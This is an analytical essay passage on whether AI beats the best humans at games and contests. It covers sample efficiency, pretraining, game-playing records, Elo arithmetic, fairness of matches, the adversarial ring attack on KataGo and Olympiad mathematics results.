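A system's sample efficiency is how much skill it gains from a given amount of practice. The usual way to measure it is to fix the amount and compare scores. In the best-known test, Atari 100k, a system may take 100,000 actions in each of 26 old Atari video games. Each action lasts four frames and the games run at 60 frames a second, so the budget is

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 4}{60} \approx 6{,}667 \text{ seconds} \approx 1.9 \text{ hours}$$

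Researchers then convert the score in each game to a common scale:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{AI score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

A player pressing buttons at random scores 0% and the human scores 100%. The human is a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours, so the AI and the human had nearly the same amount of play.

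DeepMind's 2015 Atari program needed about 38 days of play per game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye et al., 2021) presented EfficientZero, which reached a median of 109% of the human score with two hours of play per game. EfficientZero used extra computation to make up for having less play. It learned a model of each game, planned with that model, and went over its stored experience many times. By this measure, AI was learning Atari games about as fast as people by 2021.

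The measure is narrow, though. Atari games have simple screens and at most 18 possible actions, and most award points often. A tester with two hours' practice also plays far below the level of the best humans, the standard the thesis uses. *Language and Thought* (2025) still held that game-playing systems generally need orders of magnitude more practice than people, and that no system could learn almost any video game as quickly as a person.

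Once a language model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed, and an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) improves by keeping notes on what went wrong. In 2026 Guo and colleagues compared four such self-improving agents with 32 students, who played 709 matches of three competitive games between them. Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, a Japanese digest of the study, reports that within about ten matches the students mostly stopped grabbing the move with the largest immediate gain and began to look ahead. On the study's measures of behaviour, 29 of the 32 improved. The agents also reflected on their games, but this led only to brief, patchy improvements in their play. Each student played perhaps twenty matches, so this is a large difference in sample efficiency, at least for agents of this kind.

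### How pretraining can replace practice

Like all language models, the agents in Guo's study had already gone through pretraining, their initial training on text. That text includes rulebooks, strategy guides, annotated games and a lot of discussion by players. A model that has learned to predict it has some idea of what to try in a game before playing for the first time.

Even a rough idea of which choices are right can save an enormous amount of practice. Suppose winning takes 20 right choices in a row, with four options each time. A player who chooses at random succeeds about once in $4^{20}$, or 1.1 trillion, attempts. If pretraining has raised the chance of the right choice to 80% at every step, the probability of success is $0.8^{20} \approx 0.0115$, or about once in 87 attempts, so there are successful attempts for reinforcement learning to reward.

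The same arithmetic works in reverse. If pretraining favours the wrong options and leaves the right one only a 10% chance each time, success comes once in $10^{20}$ attempts, about 90 million times less often than by pure chance. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes this problem in ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The models' expectations from other video games help when they fit the new one, but otherwise each further action tends to reinforce the misreading. Gregory Kamradt, president of the foundation that runs the test, similarly complained in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that the models mistake a new game for one they know.

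Pretraining is a very large amount of practice, done in advance and shared among all contests. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on over 15 trillion tokens, each about three-quarters of a word. A person who takes in 50,000 words a day reaches about 1.1 billion in 60 years. The models' total is about 10,000 times larger, close to the ratio for Dota.

*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful test of whether this reading replaces play. In speedrunning, people compete to finish a video game in the shortest time, and the study had language-model agents try to do the same in nine games. It paired famous games with obscure open-source games of the same kind, such as *Super Mario Brothers* with *SuperTux*, because the models would have read far more about the famous ones. In the main version of the test, an agent submits a complete list of button presses, learns how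 far it got in the game, and revises the list, usually 200 times.

No agent beat a human record. The closest agents took 118% of the record time on *SuperTux*, starting without any example of a successful run. Pretraining seems to have taught them how platform games work in general, which they could then build on over 200 revisions. If they had relied on memorised routes instead, they should have come closer on *Mario*. However, far fewer people compete at *SuperTux*, so its record may be easier to beat.

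Reading a lot about a game doesn't guarantee skill at it either. *Pokémon* is one of the most thoroughly documented games, but in live play the best agent took 160,021 frames to earn the first badge, against a human record of about 40,435. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested models on *Zork*, a 1977 text adventure with complete walkthroughs all over the internet. The models kept repeating commands that had already failed and did not learn from their mistakes between sessions.

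Fujinuma and colleagues also found that an example can hurt performance. They gave agents a slow but successful run of a level, 9,498 frames long, and asked them to improve it. All seven new runs were within 12% of the original's length. When the same models worked without the example, five out of six finished the level roughly four to five times faster. The sixth reached the goal only with the example. The number of examples is therefore a crude measure of practice, because the effect of a single example can differ so much between agents.

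### Togelius on unfamiliar games

The computer scientist Julian Togelius and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that AI is still bad at learning unfamiliar video games. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as saying that when a language model is given such a game, "the result is almost certain failure".

The paper describes a limitation of each main method. Reinforcement learning tends to overfit, so the system plays well only in the situations it trained on. Changing the colours or positions of objects on the screen can ruin its play, according to *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a summary from NYU, Togelius's university. Planning by search is more general but needs a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models have learned from text instead of from sequences of game states and actions. Their successes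 at well-known games often depend on tools that people built for that one game to read the screen, keep notes and carry out moves, and their performance drops sharply without these tools.

The authors attribute human speed to a lifetime of experience with objects, space and other people, and to designers tailoring games to this knowledge. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) gives some independent support to the idea that people need little play to get started. It studied hundreds of people on 121 new games and concluded that beginners choose sensible moves by quickly imagining a few continuations without looking far ahead. But this prior experience makes comparing playing times less fair than it sounds, because the person's ten hours leave out twenty years of relevant experience, much as a language model's hours of play leave out its pretraining.

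The numbers in Popular Science's account give the argument only weak support. An AI driven by a kind of artificial curiosity may need four million keyboard inputs, or about 37 hours, to finish a game, while people usually work out new mechanics in under ten hours. That ratio of about four is far smaller than the ratios for Dota or chess, and it compares finishing a game with understanding how it works. The failures of language models were better evidence at the time. Togelius had recently updated an older benchmark of simple video games for them, and in NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* he said, "They absolutely suck." *AI GameStore* (2026) tested seven models on 100 games modelled on popular app-store titles. The best model got 8.5% of the median human score, although the test set-up may have slowed its reactions.

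The strongest wording, "almost certain failure", no longer fairly describes how the best models do at small, unfamiliar puzzle games. When Push to Talk interviewed Kamradt, no leading model had scored even 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to the ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

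These results don't meet the paper's main challenge, which is much harder. It requires an AI to win any of the top 100 games on Steam (a large online games shop) or the iOS App Store, without having trained on them, in about the playing time a person would need. In October, agents on SpeedrunBench were still far behind people on longer games. In November, however, Togelius (2026) wrote in *Advice for young researchers* that AI agents were "in some senses, superhuman" at coding and mathematics. Two years earlier, he had found them mediocre at coding and terrible at mathematics. This is consistent with the paper, which treats programming as a game with clear rules and immediate feedback that AI has mastered through extensive training.

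Even if the paper is right about all of this, it doesn't contradict the thesis, which puts no limit on how much an AI may practise. Each of those 100 games is software, so a developer who wanted to beat people at one could, in principle, run thousands of copies for months. The paper's claim matters for the thesis only in contests where nobody can do that.

### If every failure means too few examples

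In comment 57 under Aaronson's talk, Michael Brunnbauer discussed contests of this kind, such as field exercises and real wars. Practising for them by self-play requires a model of the battlefield, and he warned that any assumption in the model "might create a vulnerability". For example, the designers have to assume how far a drone can fly in bad weather or how long a cut-off unit will hold out, and a real enemy will look for wrong assumptions. He saw a similar difficulty in the arts and sciences, where people decide slowly what is new and interesting, though he granted that this might fall under the condition on objective rules instead.

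*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) makes a related proposal for games whose rules change during play, with no warning, no earlier data and no simulator. Practice can't prepare anyone for changes that have no precedent. But if the changes come from some fixed range, a developer can generate thousands of them and train a system to adapt.

The wording of the thesis also lets a defender excuse any AI that keeps losing at a contest by saying it hasn't had suitably many examples yet. If "suitably many" means as many as the AI needs to win, the thesis means only that AI will win once it has what it needs to win, which no result could support or refute.

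The remedy is to settle which contests offer enough practice before anyone knows who wins them. The condition concerns what an AI *can* get, so the quantity to fix is the supply. Let $m$ be the number of copies of the contest that developers can run at once, $T$ the time until the deadline, $d$ the time one example takes, and $L$ the number of examples in a long expert career. A contest then qualifies if

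$$\frac{m\,T}{d} \geq k\,L$$

where $k$ is a number of human careers that both sides agree on in advance. The Dota ratio suggests $k = 10{,}000$ as a generous choice.

For chess, $L$ is 109,500 games, so the contest must offer about 1.1 billion. DeepMind's computers produced AlphaZero's 44 million games in nine hours. At that rate they would have needed just over nine days to produce 1.1 billion, so chess easily qualifies. Now suppose an officer takes part in 20 large military field exercises during a career. The requirement is then 200,000 exercises, which would take an army that holds ten a year 20,000 years. Real exercises therefore don't qualify, and the thesis doesn't cover them.

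Simulated exercises could change this, but only if they are good enough. The two sides also have to agree beforehand on how to judge that. One way is to have commanders whose results in real exercises are known compete in the simulator. If the simulator ranks them in much the same order, its examples count. For a full-scale war there are hardly any results to compare with, so Brunnbauer's hardest case stays outside the thesis.

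If an AI loses a qualifying contest at the deadline, the loss counts against the thesis even if the developers practised little or used bad examples, because they could have had more and better ones. A win in a contest that doesn't qualify, perhaps because pretraining made up for the missing practice, doesn't support the thesis.

Setting $k = 10{,}000$ excuses AI from exactly those contests in which people do well because they learn from little, so smaller values should be tested too. Setting $k = 1$ and holding the AI to that amount of practice gives a much bolder forecast than Aaronson's, close to the challenge set by Togelius and his colleagues. *Language and Thought* accepts a similar test. It argues that strong general reasoning in AI depends on training on language, and that a game-playing system without such training would disprove this if it learned new games at human-like rates.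 The programmer vjeux has offered $10,000 for passing a small version of the test, in which an AI must beat the game *Gambonanza* without any prior knowledge of it, as he did himself in about two hours.

Learning new games quickly can also count as a contest, and then each example is a whole game. If a keen player learns 500 games in a lifetime, $k = 10{,}000$ means five million games. Steam sells a little over 100,000, so developers would have to generate nearly all the rest. The generated games would count only if the systems that learned them fastest were also the fastest at learning games designed by people.

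## Board, card and video games, and what counts as beating the best player

Games fit the conditions of the thesis better than almost any other contest. The rules determine who has won, and a computer can usually play as many practice games as a developer will pay for. If AI could not beat the best humans at games, it would be unlikely to match them in other contests.

### The record

The table's last column uses "current paradigm" in Aaronson's broad sense. The table leaves out Arimaa, a board game its inventor designed to be hard for computers.

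| Game | System | Year | Opponents | Result | Current paradigm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | TD-Gammon | 1992 | Bill Robertie, a former world champion | Lost a 40-game series by one point | Yes |
| Chess | Deep Blue | 1997 | Garry Kasparov, world champion | Won 3½–2½ | No |
| Chess | AlphaZero | 2017 | Stockfish, a leading program | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | Yes |
| Go | AlphaGo | 2016 | Lee Sedol | Won 4–1 | Yes |
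| Poker, two players | Libratus | 2017 | Four leading specialists | Won over 120,000 hands | No |
| Poker, six players | Pluribus | 2019 | Professionals, five at a time | Won over 10,000 hands | No |
| Poker, two players | ReBeL | 2020 | Dong Kim, a leading specialist | Won over 7,500 hands | Yes |
| Dota 2, with 17 of 117 heroes | OpenAI Five | 2019 | OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 | Yes |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar | 2019 | Players on the official European servers | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players | Yes |
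| Diplomacy | Cicero | 2022 | 82 people in an online league | Top 10% of those who played more than once | Yes |
| Stratego | Ataraxos | 2025 | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss | Yes |
| Generals.io | Self-play agent | 2026 | The two strongest humans | Won 189–67 and 32–18 | Yes |

Deep Blue doesn't count towards the thesis because experts wrote its rules for judging positions. Stockfish still worked in much the same way twenty years later, when AlphaZero beat it. It scored a position by adding up many hand-made features, such as the king's safety, each with its own weight. Silver and colleagues report that Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, but AlphaZero's network had learned which positions were worth examining. AlphaZero never played a formal match against a human champion, so the claim that it plays superhuman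 chess is an inference from its win over Stockfish.

Poker players have hidden cards, which makes a good decision harder to define. The value of a bluff depends on how often the player would bet the same way with a good hand, because opponents stop folding to someone who bluffs too much. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, learned to handle this without a neural network. It played against itself, calculated at each decision how much every alternative would have earned, and gradually shifted towards the better ones. Pluribus used a similar method to win at six-player poker, even though self-play has no theoretical guarantee of working there. ReBeL, from Facebook's research laboratory, combined self-play with a neural network and search, which brought two-player poker within the current paradigm.

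Stratego hides far more information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns a piece's identity only when it fights. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, put the number of possible arrangements above $10^{33}$, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The best poker methods require too much computation at that scale, and human players stayed ahead despite a research effort that spent millions of dollars on computation.

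Ataraxos, the program Sokota and colleagues built, cost a few thousand dollars to train. One of its networks learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them, both by self-play without human games. Self-play with hidden information tends to cycle between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the team penalized one-sided strategies. The penalty and the size of each update started large, and the team reduced them together later in training. A third network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from self-play games, where the true pieces were available for training. During a real game, Ataraxos uses this network to fill in the hidden pieces in many plausible ways, plays out its candidate moves in each version, and shifts towards the moves that do best.

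Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used an even simpler method. In Generals.io, two players spread armies across a grid, with half a second per turn, and see only the squares next to their own. Whoever captures the other's general wins. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, always playing against its own latest version and rewarded only for the result. Random moves hardly ever reach the enemy general on a full-size map, so the team started the generals two to six squares apart and widened the gap in five stages. The agent then came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month run on the public server.

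Diplomacy is the hardest case for self-play, because its seven players negotiate in private and can break their promises. Meta's Cicero combined a language model with a planning program and learned from records of human games. It scored more than twice the human average over 40 games, which is still short of the best human performance. Another Meta program, Diplodocus, ranked first by Elo in a 200-game tournament of the version without messages.

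### Games without a clear win

StarCraft II is the best-documented case in which AI stopped short of the top. DeepMind (2019) presented AlphaStar as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game. But Rock Paper Shotgun noted that it could not beat the very best players. It ranked in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players, so about 135 people could have been at or above its level. This result does not meet the thesis's standard, which requires AI to match the best players.

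OpenAI Five did beat the world champions, but not at full Dota 2. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the match allowed 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. Each game uses ten different heroes, so the restriction cut the possible selections from about 89 trillion to

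$$\binom{17}{10} = 19{,}448$$

Hand-written rules also set the order in which the heroes bought items. The restricted game is still a contest with objective rules, so the win supports the thesis. It doesn't settle whether AI can match the best players at the full game, in which professionals must know how all the heroes interact.

In November 2025, Elon Musk challenged T1, the world champions in the team game League of Legends, to play Grok 5, a model from his company xAI. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, the model would have to watch the screen through a camera and react no faster than a professional. T1 accepted, but the match still had no date in April 2026. Lee Sang-hyeok, the T1 player known as Faker, expected his team to win.

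Other games have only partial results. In bridge, a French program called NooK did better than eight world champions in 2022, but only at playing the cards as declarer, against robot defenders. The contest left out bidding, which is half the game and in which partners exchange information through a code they must explain to their opponents. At a 2021 competition in NetHack, a dungeon game that experts can win many times in a row, hand-written programs beat the neural networks and no entry came close to finishing the game, though that result is old by the standards of AI. Cicero played Diplomacy with five-minute turns, whereas people often negotiate for hours or days. A reader of Aaronson's 2022 poem joked that at least computers still couldn't play Magic: The Gathering, a card game with tens of thousands of different cards.

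All these games have objective rules, and developers can simulate most of them with little computation. The thesis therefore predicts that AI will win them. Lack of interest could explain some of the delay, since few groups have spent as much on bridge as DeepMind spent on Go, but that explanation gets weaker as computation gets cheaper.

*AlphaDefect* (2026), a paper on an AI for the single-player card game Slay the Spire 2, gives figures that show how far typical players are from the best. Players who uploaded their results at the game's difficulty level 10 won between 14.8% and 19.9% of their runs, depending on the character. Of those with at least 20 runs, between 0.9% and 5.1% won at least 80% of the time. An AI that won 30% of its runs would therefore be well above the typical player but far below the best. Two earlier systems had lower win rates than that, between 1.6% and 27.2%.

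### How general language models play

The systems in the table were built for one game or a small family of games, and general language models play much worse. In August 2025, Google opened Kaggle Game Arena, a site where language models play each other at strategy games. Google conceded at the time that Stockfish or AlphaZero would beat every leading model "without a doubt" (Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*). The site ranks models by running over a hundred games between every pair, so its rankings don't directly compare them with grandmasters.

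More recent models can do better when a second program handles the details. *JEV-Star* (2026) paired OpenAI's GPT-6, which planned, with a fast controller that moved the units in StarCraft II. They won all four completed matches against built-in opponents that don't cheat, including two against the strongest. The controller alone reached the 20-minute limit without a win. Two games against the strongest opponent are a very small sample, and the built-in opponent is a weak test. Versions of AlphaStar that had only imitated human replays already beat a built-in opponent in most of their games, and the one DeepMind tested on the public servers ranked above 84% of players, far below professionals.

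The thesis requires only that some AI on the current paradigm win each contest, so this weakness doesn't count against it. It would matter for the stronger claim that a single model will beat everyone at everything.

### Elo ratings and the length of a match

Chess players compare strength by Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

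$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest rating any person has reached, and commenters under the 2022 poem put the best engines at about 3500. Against a champion rated 2850, such an engine has an advantage of 650 points, so

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-1.625}} \approx \frac{1}{1.0237} \approx 0.98$$

In a match of 100 games, the engine should score about 98 points, for example from 96 wins and 4 draws. This is approximate because engines get their ratings mostly from games against other engines, so the engine and human rating scales may have drifted apart.

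The formula can also convert an average score of $s$ into a rating gap of $400 \log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$ points. AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish without losing a game, which implies a gap of only 100 points. Silver and colleagues remark that frequent draws compress the scale in chess, so equal gaps in different games don't mean equal superiority.

Short matches give very uncertain estimates. The last column below shows how often a machine exactly as strong as its opponent would do at least this well by luck, ignoring draws.

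| Match | Machine's share of the points | Implied Elo gap | Chance between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 3½–2½ | 58% | 58 | 50% |
| AlphaGo–Lee Sedol, 4–1 | 80% | 241 | 19% |
| OpenAI Five–OG, 2–0 | 100% | no finite value | 25% |
| Ataraxos–Niemeijer, 17–3 | 85% | 301 | 0.03% |
| Generals.io agent, 32–18 | 64% | 100 | 3% |
| Generals.io agent, 189–67 | 74% | 180 | under one in a billion |

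The most famous matches are the weakest evidence because they were short. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, a result that chance could explain. Chess is settled because engines have become so strong in the decades since that champions no longer play them on level terms. In Go, AlphaGo followed its win over Lee Sedol by beating Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017. The Stratego and Generals.io matches were long enough to be convincing without later results.

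### Fairness

A rating measures who wins under the conditions of the match, and losers have often objected to those conditions. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) sorts these objections into seven dimensions of fairness.

| Dimension | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side can see, and in what form | The first AlphaStar saw the whole map at once |
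| Output | Available actions, speed and precision | AlphaStar needed no mouse |
| Experience | Amount of practice | OpenAI Five had played for 45,000 years |
| Knowledge | Prepared material, including material on the opponent | Deep Blue had a database of openings |
| Compute | Computing power | Deep Blue ran on purpose-built chips |
| Psychological | Exposure to fear, stress and fatigue | Kasparov had to rest |
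| Common sense | Knowledge of the wider world | People know to collect coins and avoid fire |

The dispute over Deep Blue concerned knowledge and psychology. Kasparov complained that he had not been able to study its earlier games, while the IBM team could study his whole career. The team prepared most thoroughly for the openings it expected from him, but Canaan and colleagues quote the developers as saying that none of the preparation aimed at Kasparov came up in the match. That answers only part of his complaint, because a champion who has seen none of the opponent's games loses the chance to prepare, even if the opponent's own preparation goes unused.

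The main complaint about AlphaStar was its speed. In December 2018, it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), 5–0 each, although TLO was not playing his usual race. DeepMind argued that AlphaStar took fewer actions per minute than either player. Korzekwa (2019) checked the recordings in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. In one game, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa averaged 270. Over their fastest five seconds, the rates were 495 and 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by flicking between groups of units without giving them orders, whereas AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, when every action was an accurate order.

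Korzekwa found that professionals playing each other mostly peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute during combat, and he doubted that anyone exceeded 450 once he left out repeated clicks and orders unrelated to the fighting. In the games AlphaStar won against MaNa, its lowest peak was just under 500. He concluded that the difference in speed was large enough to have substantially influenced the result, but stressed that the comparison is hard to make.

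DeepMind then tightened the limits. Vice reported a maximum of 22 distinct actions in five seconds, equal to 264 a minute, and a delay of 110 milliseconds before each reaction. AlphaStar also had to move a camera around the map. It reached its 99.8% under these conditions, which TLO approved. In smaller experiments, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues found that lowering the limit on actions made the program worse, as expected, but so did raising the limit (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). They suspected that the faster versions spent their training on perfecting combat instead of learning a variety of strategies.

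Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would need a machine practically identical to a flesh-and-blood human. They infer that no victory in a single game can show human-level intelligence. The thesis makes no claim about intelligence, so it needs a less demanding standard, and one of their observations suggests it. Contests between people regulate input and output, for instance through weight classes and drug bans, but they don't handicap players for knowledge, calculation or calm nerves, which count as skill.

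By that standard, AlphaStar's early wins don't count, because tournaments expect everyone to use a mouse and a screen. OpenAI Five is a borderline case. It received details about every visible unit at once, which a person would have to click to see. One journalist compared it to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy", and human players have been disqualified for using such mice. Deep Blue's preparation is acceptable, though its secrecy would be awkward in a sport where players' games are public. Players and developers can avoid most of these arguments by setting the limits in advance, as Faker said the two sides would do for reaction speed in League of Legends (NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話*).

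### How people beat KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In 2022 it was the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it.

Their attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against an early, weak version and moved on to stronger ones that searched more deeply. Training it took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

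The attacker played Go so poorly that amateurs beat it easily. It beat KataGo by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. In Go, a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it, and KataGo did not detect that its ring was running out of these points. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture, often one move before. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, well beyond what KataGo needs to be superhuman. With ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

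One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the games and then carried out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other top Go programs.

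KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but more training restored much of its success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one, they trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. Each row below gives the win rate of an attacker trained against, or adapted to, one version.

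| Version of KataGo, or similar program | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with further positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

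The defences made attacks harder: one new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096. But none of them taught the program the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group, which a beginner can grasp in a few minutes. Another attacker found a trick without rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing. Because the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that trains only against its own style may never encounter such positions.

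The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and a human expert could still reproduce attacks on it by hand. The results can't show whether the same is true of the networks in use at the end of 2026.

### Which opponent the thesis needs

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Elo gives each player a single rating, so it cannot predict all three results. AlphaZero is called superhuman at chess because it beat Stockfish, and so should beat everyone Stockfish beats, including the best humans. That inference is usually sound, but it can fail in the same way.

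Let $u(x, y)$ again be the average payoff to strategy $x$ against strategy $y$. A program's strength can then mean three things:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\,[u(x, y)]}_{\text{normal opponents}} \qquad \underbrace{\min_{y}\, u(x, y)}_{\text{worst opponent}} \qquad \underbrace{\min_{y \in H}\, u(x, y)}_{\text{worst human opponent}}$$

$Q$ is the usual mix of opponents, and $H$ is the set of strategies that people can learn and carry out under the rules of the contest.

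A league table measures strength against typical opponents. If KataGo wins only 10% of its games against the one opponent in twenty who knows the ring attack, but wins every game against the others, it still scores 95.5% and comes first. Strength against the most dangerous possible opponent is far harder, since it requires nearly perfect play. The thesis is about matching the best humans, so it requires strength against the most dangerous *human* opponent, because a champion in a match may use any legal strategy, however strange it looks.

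KataGo failed that test in 2022. The failure counts even though a machine found the attack, and nobody is known to have used it in the years KataGo had been public, since 2019. Professionals learn openings from engines all the time, and nobody deducts those from human performance. A better defence of the thesis is that it concerns the best AI on the current paradigm, not one program with fixed weights. Developers may patch the program, give it more time to think, or let it adapt during a match, which Tseng and colleagues suggest as protection against such attacks. Go therefore probably supports the thesis, but a long match against experts who have prepared these attacks would be much better evidence than AlphaGo's five games.

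Ataraxos came close to meeting that standard in Stratego. Sokota and colleagues spread its 20 games against Niemeijer over three weeks, told him that it would not adapt to him, and paid him extra for each win or draw. He had time and a reason to look for weaknesses, and he won one game. At the 2025 world championship, visitors won 2 of 40 games against it. Nobody has reported training a program to attack Ataraxos, so the opponent best able to exploit it may win much more often than these players did.

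The video game results are weaker in this respect. Vinyals and colleagues state that AlphaStar's anonymous games did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. MaNa had already beaten it in a live match in January 2019 by exploiting its clumsy handling of its own units, although that version had trained for only half as long. OpenAI opened its Dota program to the public for four days, and the program won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% if the 3,140 games that people abandoned are left out. Only 29 teams beat it, but one of them won ten games in a row, so that team had almost certainly found a weakness.

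### A person plus an engine

If a person can see a mistake that the engine misses, the two together should beat the engine alone. Joseph Conlon, who raised the example of correspondence chess under Aaronson's 2022 poem, also explained how a good player chooses between engines. Stockfish is better at calculating tactics, so the player trusts it in open positions. Leela, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, is better at long-term plans, which matter more in blocked positions. The writer Gwern Branwen, however, argued that even a person who means only to copy the engine's moves weakens the team, because people have lost games by clicking on the wrong square.

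Another commenter, f3et, said that Go programs had known weaknesses as late as 2019, but that KataGo at least had since been patched. The ring attack appeared a few months later. Anyone who understood it could have overruled KataGo when its estimated chance of winning was 99%, so in those positions a person plus KataGo was much stronger than KataGo alone.

In chess, the human contribution has shrunk almost to nothing. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. In recent world championship finals of correspondence chess, where everyone may use engines and has days for each move, nearly all the games have been draws. Suppose 2% of games have a winner, and that the more skilful person wins every one of them. That person scores 51%, which corresponds to an advantage of

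$$400 \log_{10}\frac{0.51}{0.49} \approx 7 \text{ Elo points}$$

Even if 5% of games were decisive, the figure would be only 17. Teams played only other teams in these finals, so the results don't directly show how an engine would do alone. An engine left to run for days might draw just as reliably, because chess played this well probably ends in a draw.

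## Mathematics and programming contests

A chess or Go program can play the same game millions of times before it meets a champion, but the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are new to everyone, including any AI that attempts them. Contestants get three problems in each of two sessions, which last four and a half hours, and must write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Contestants must be under 20, so matching the best humans at the IMO means matching the best teenagers rather than the best research mathematicians.

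### The Olympiad and the $100 bet

Aaronson had bet Davis that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2026. A few weeks before the talk, DeepMind had published AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past Olympiads. One of Aaronson's readers took this to mean that it would score near the top of the whole contest. Davis, whose department at New York University had trained one of AlphaGeometry's developers, replied in the comments that the program handled only a limited class of geometry problems and did not extend in any obvious way to the rest of the exam. Solving only the geometry problems can earn a bronze medal but not a gold.

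He was right about the method. For the July 2024 Olympiad, DeepMind paired an improved AlphaGeometry with a separate system, AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and Willison notes that the systems took up to three days on some of them.

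A year later, Google and OpenAI entered language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the students' time limit, without tools or internet access. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. According to Willison, only 6 of 630 contestants got full marks on that problem, and only 55 others got partial marks. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, and the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score in a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). OpenAI recruited former medallists to mark its proofs.

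| Year | System | Points | Conditions | Who marked it | People with 42 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Problems translated by hand, up to three days each | Two outside mathematicians, for DeepMind | 1 of 609 |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Students' time limit, no tools | The Olympiad's graders | 5 of 630 |
| 2025 | OpenAI's research model | 35 | Students' time limit, no tools | Former medallists, for OpenAI | 5 of 630 |
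| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 each | Set time limit, no human help | The organisers, according to Xiaohongshu | 7 of 666 |
| 2026 | Four other models | 42 each | Private test by an investor | No official marking | 7 of 666 |

The 35 points were enough for gold, so Aaronson won the bet in July 2025, whether "by 2026" meant the beginning or the end of that year. The only objection Davis could have raised is that the Olympiad doesn't give medals to machines. Neither man seems to have announced whether the $100 was paid.

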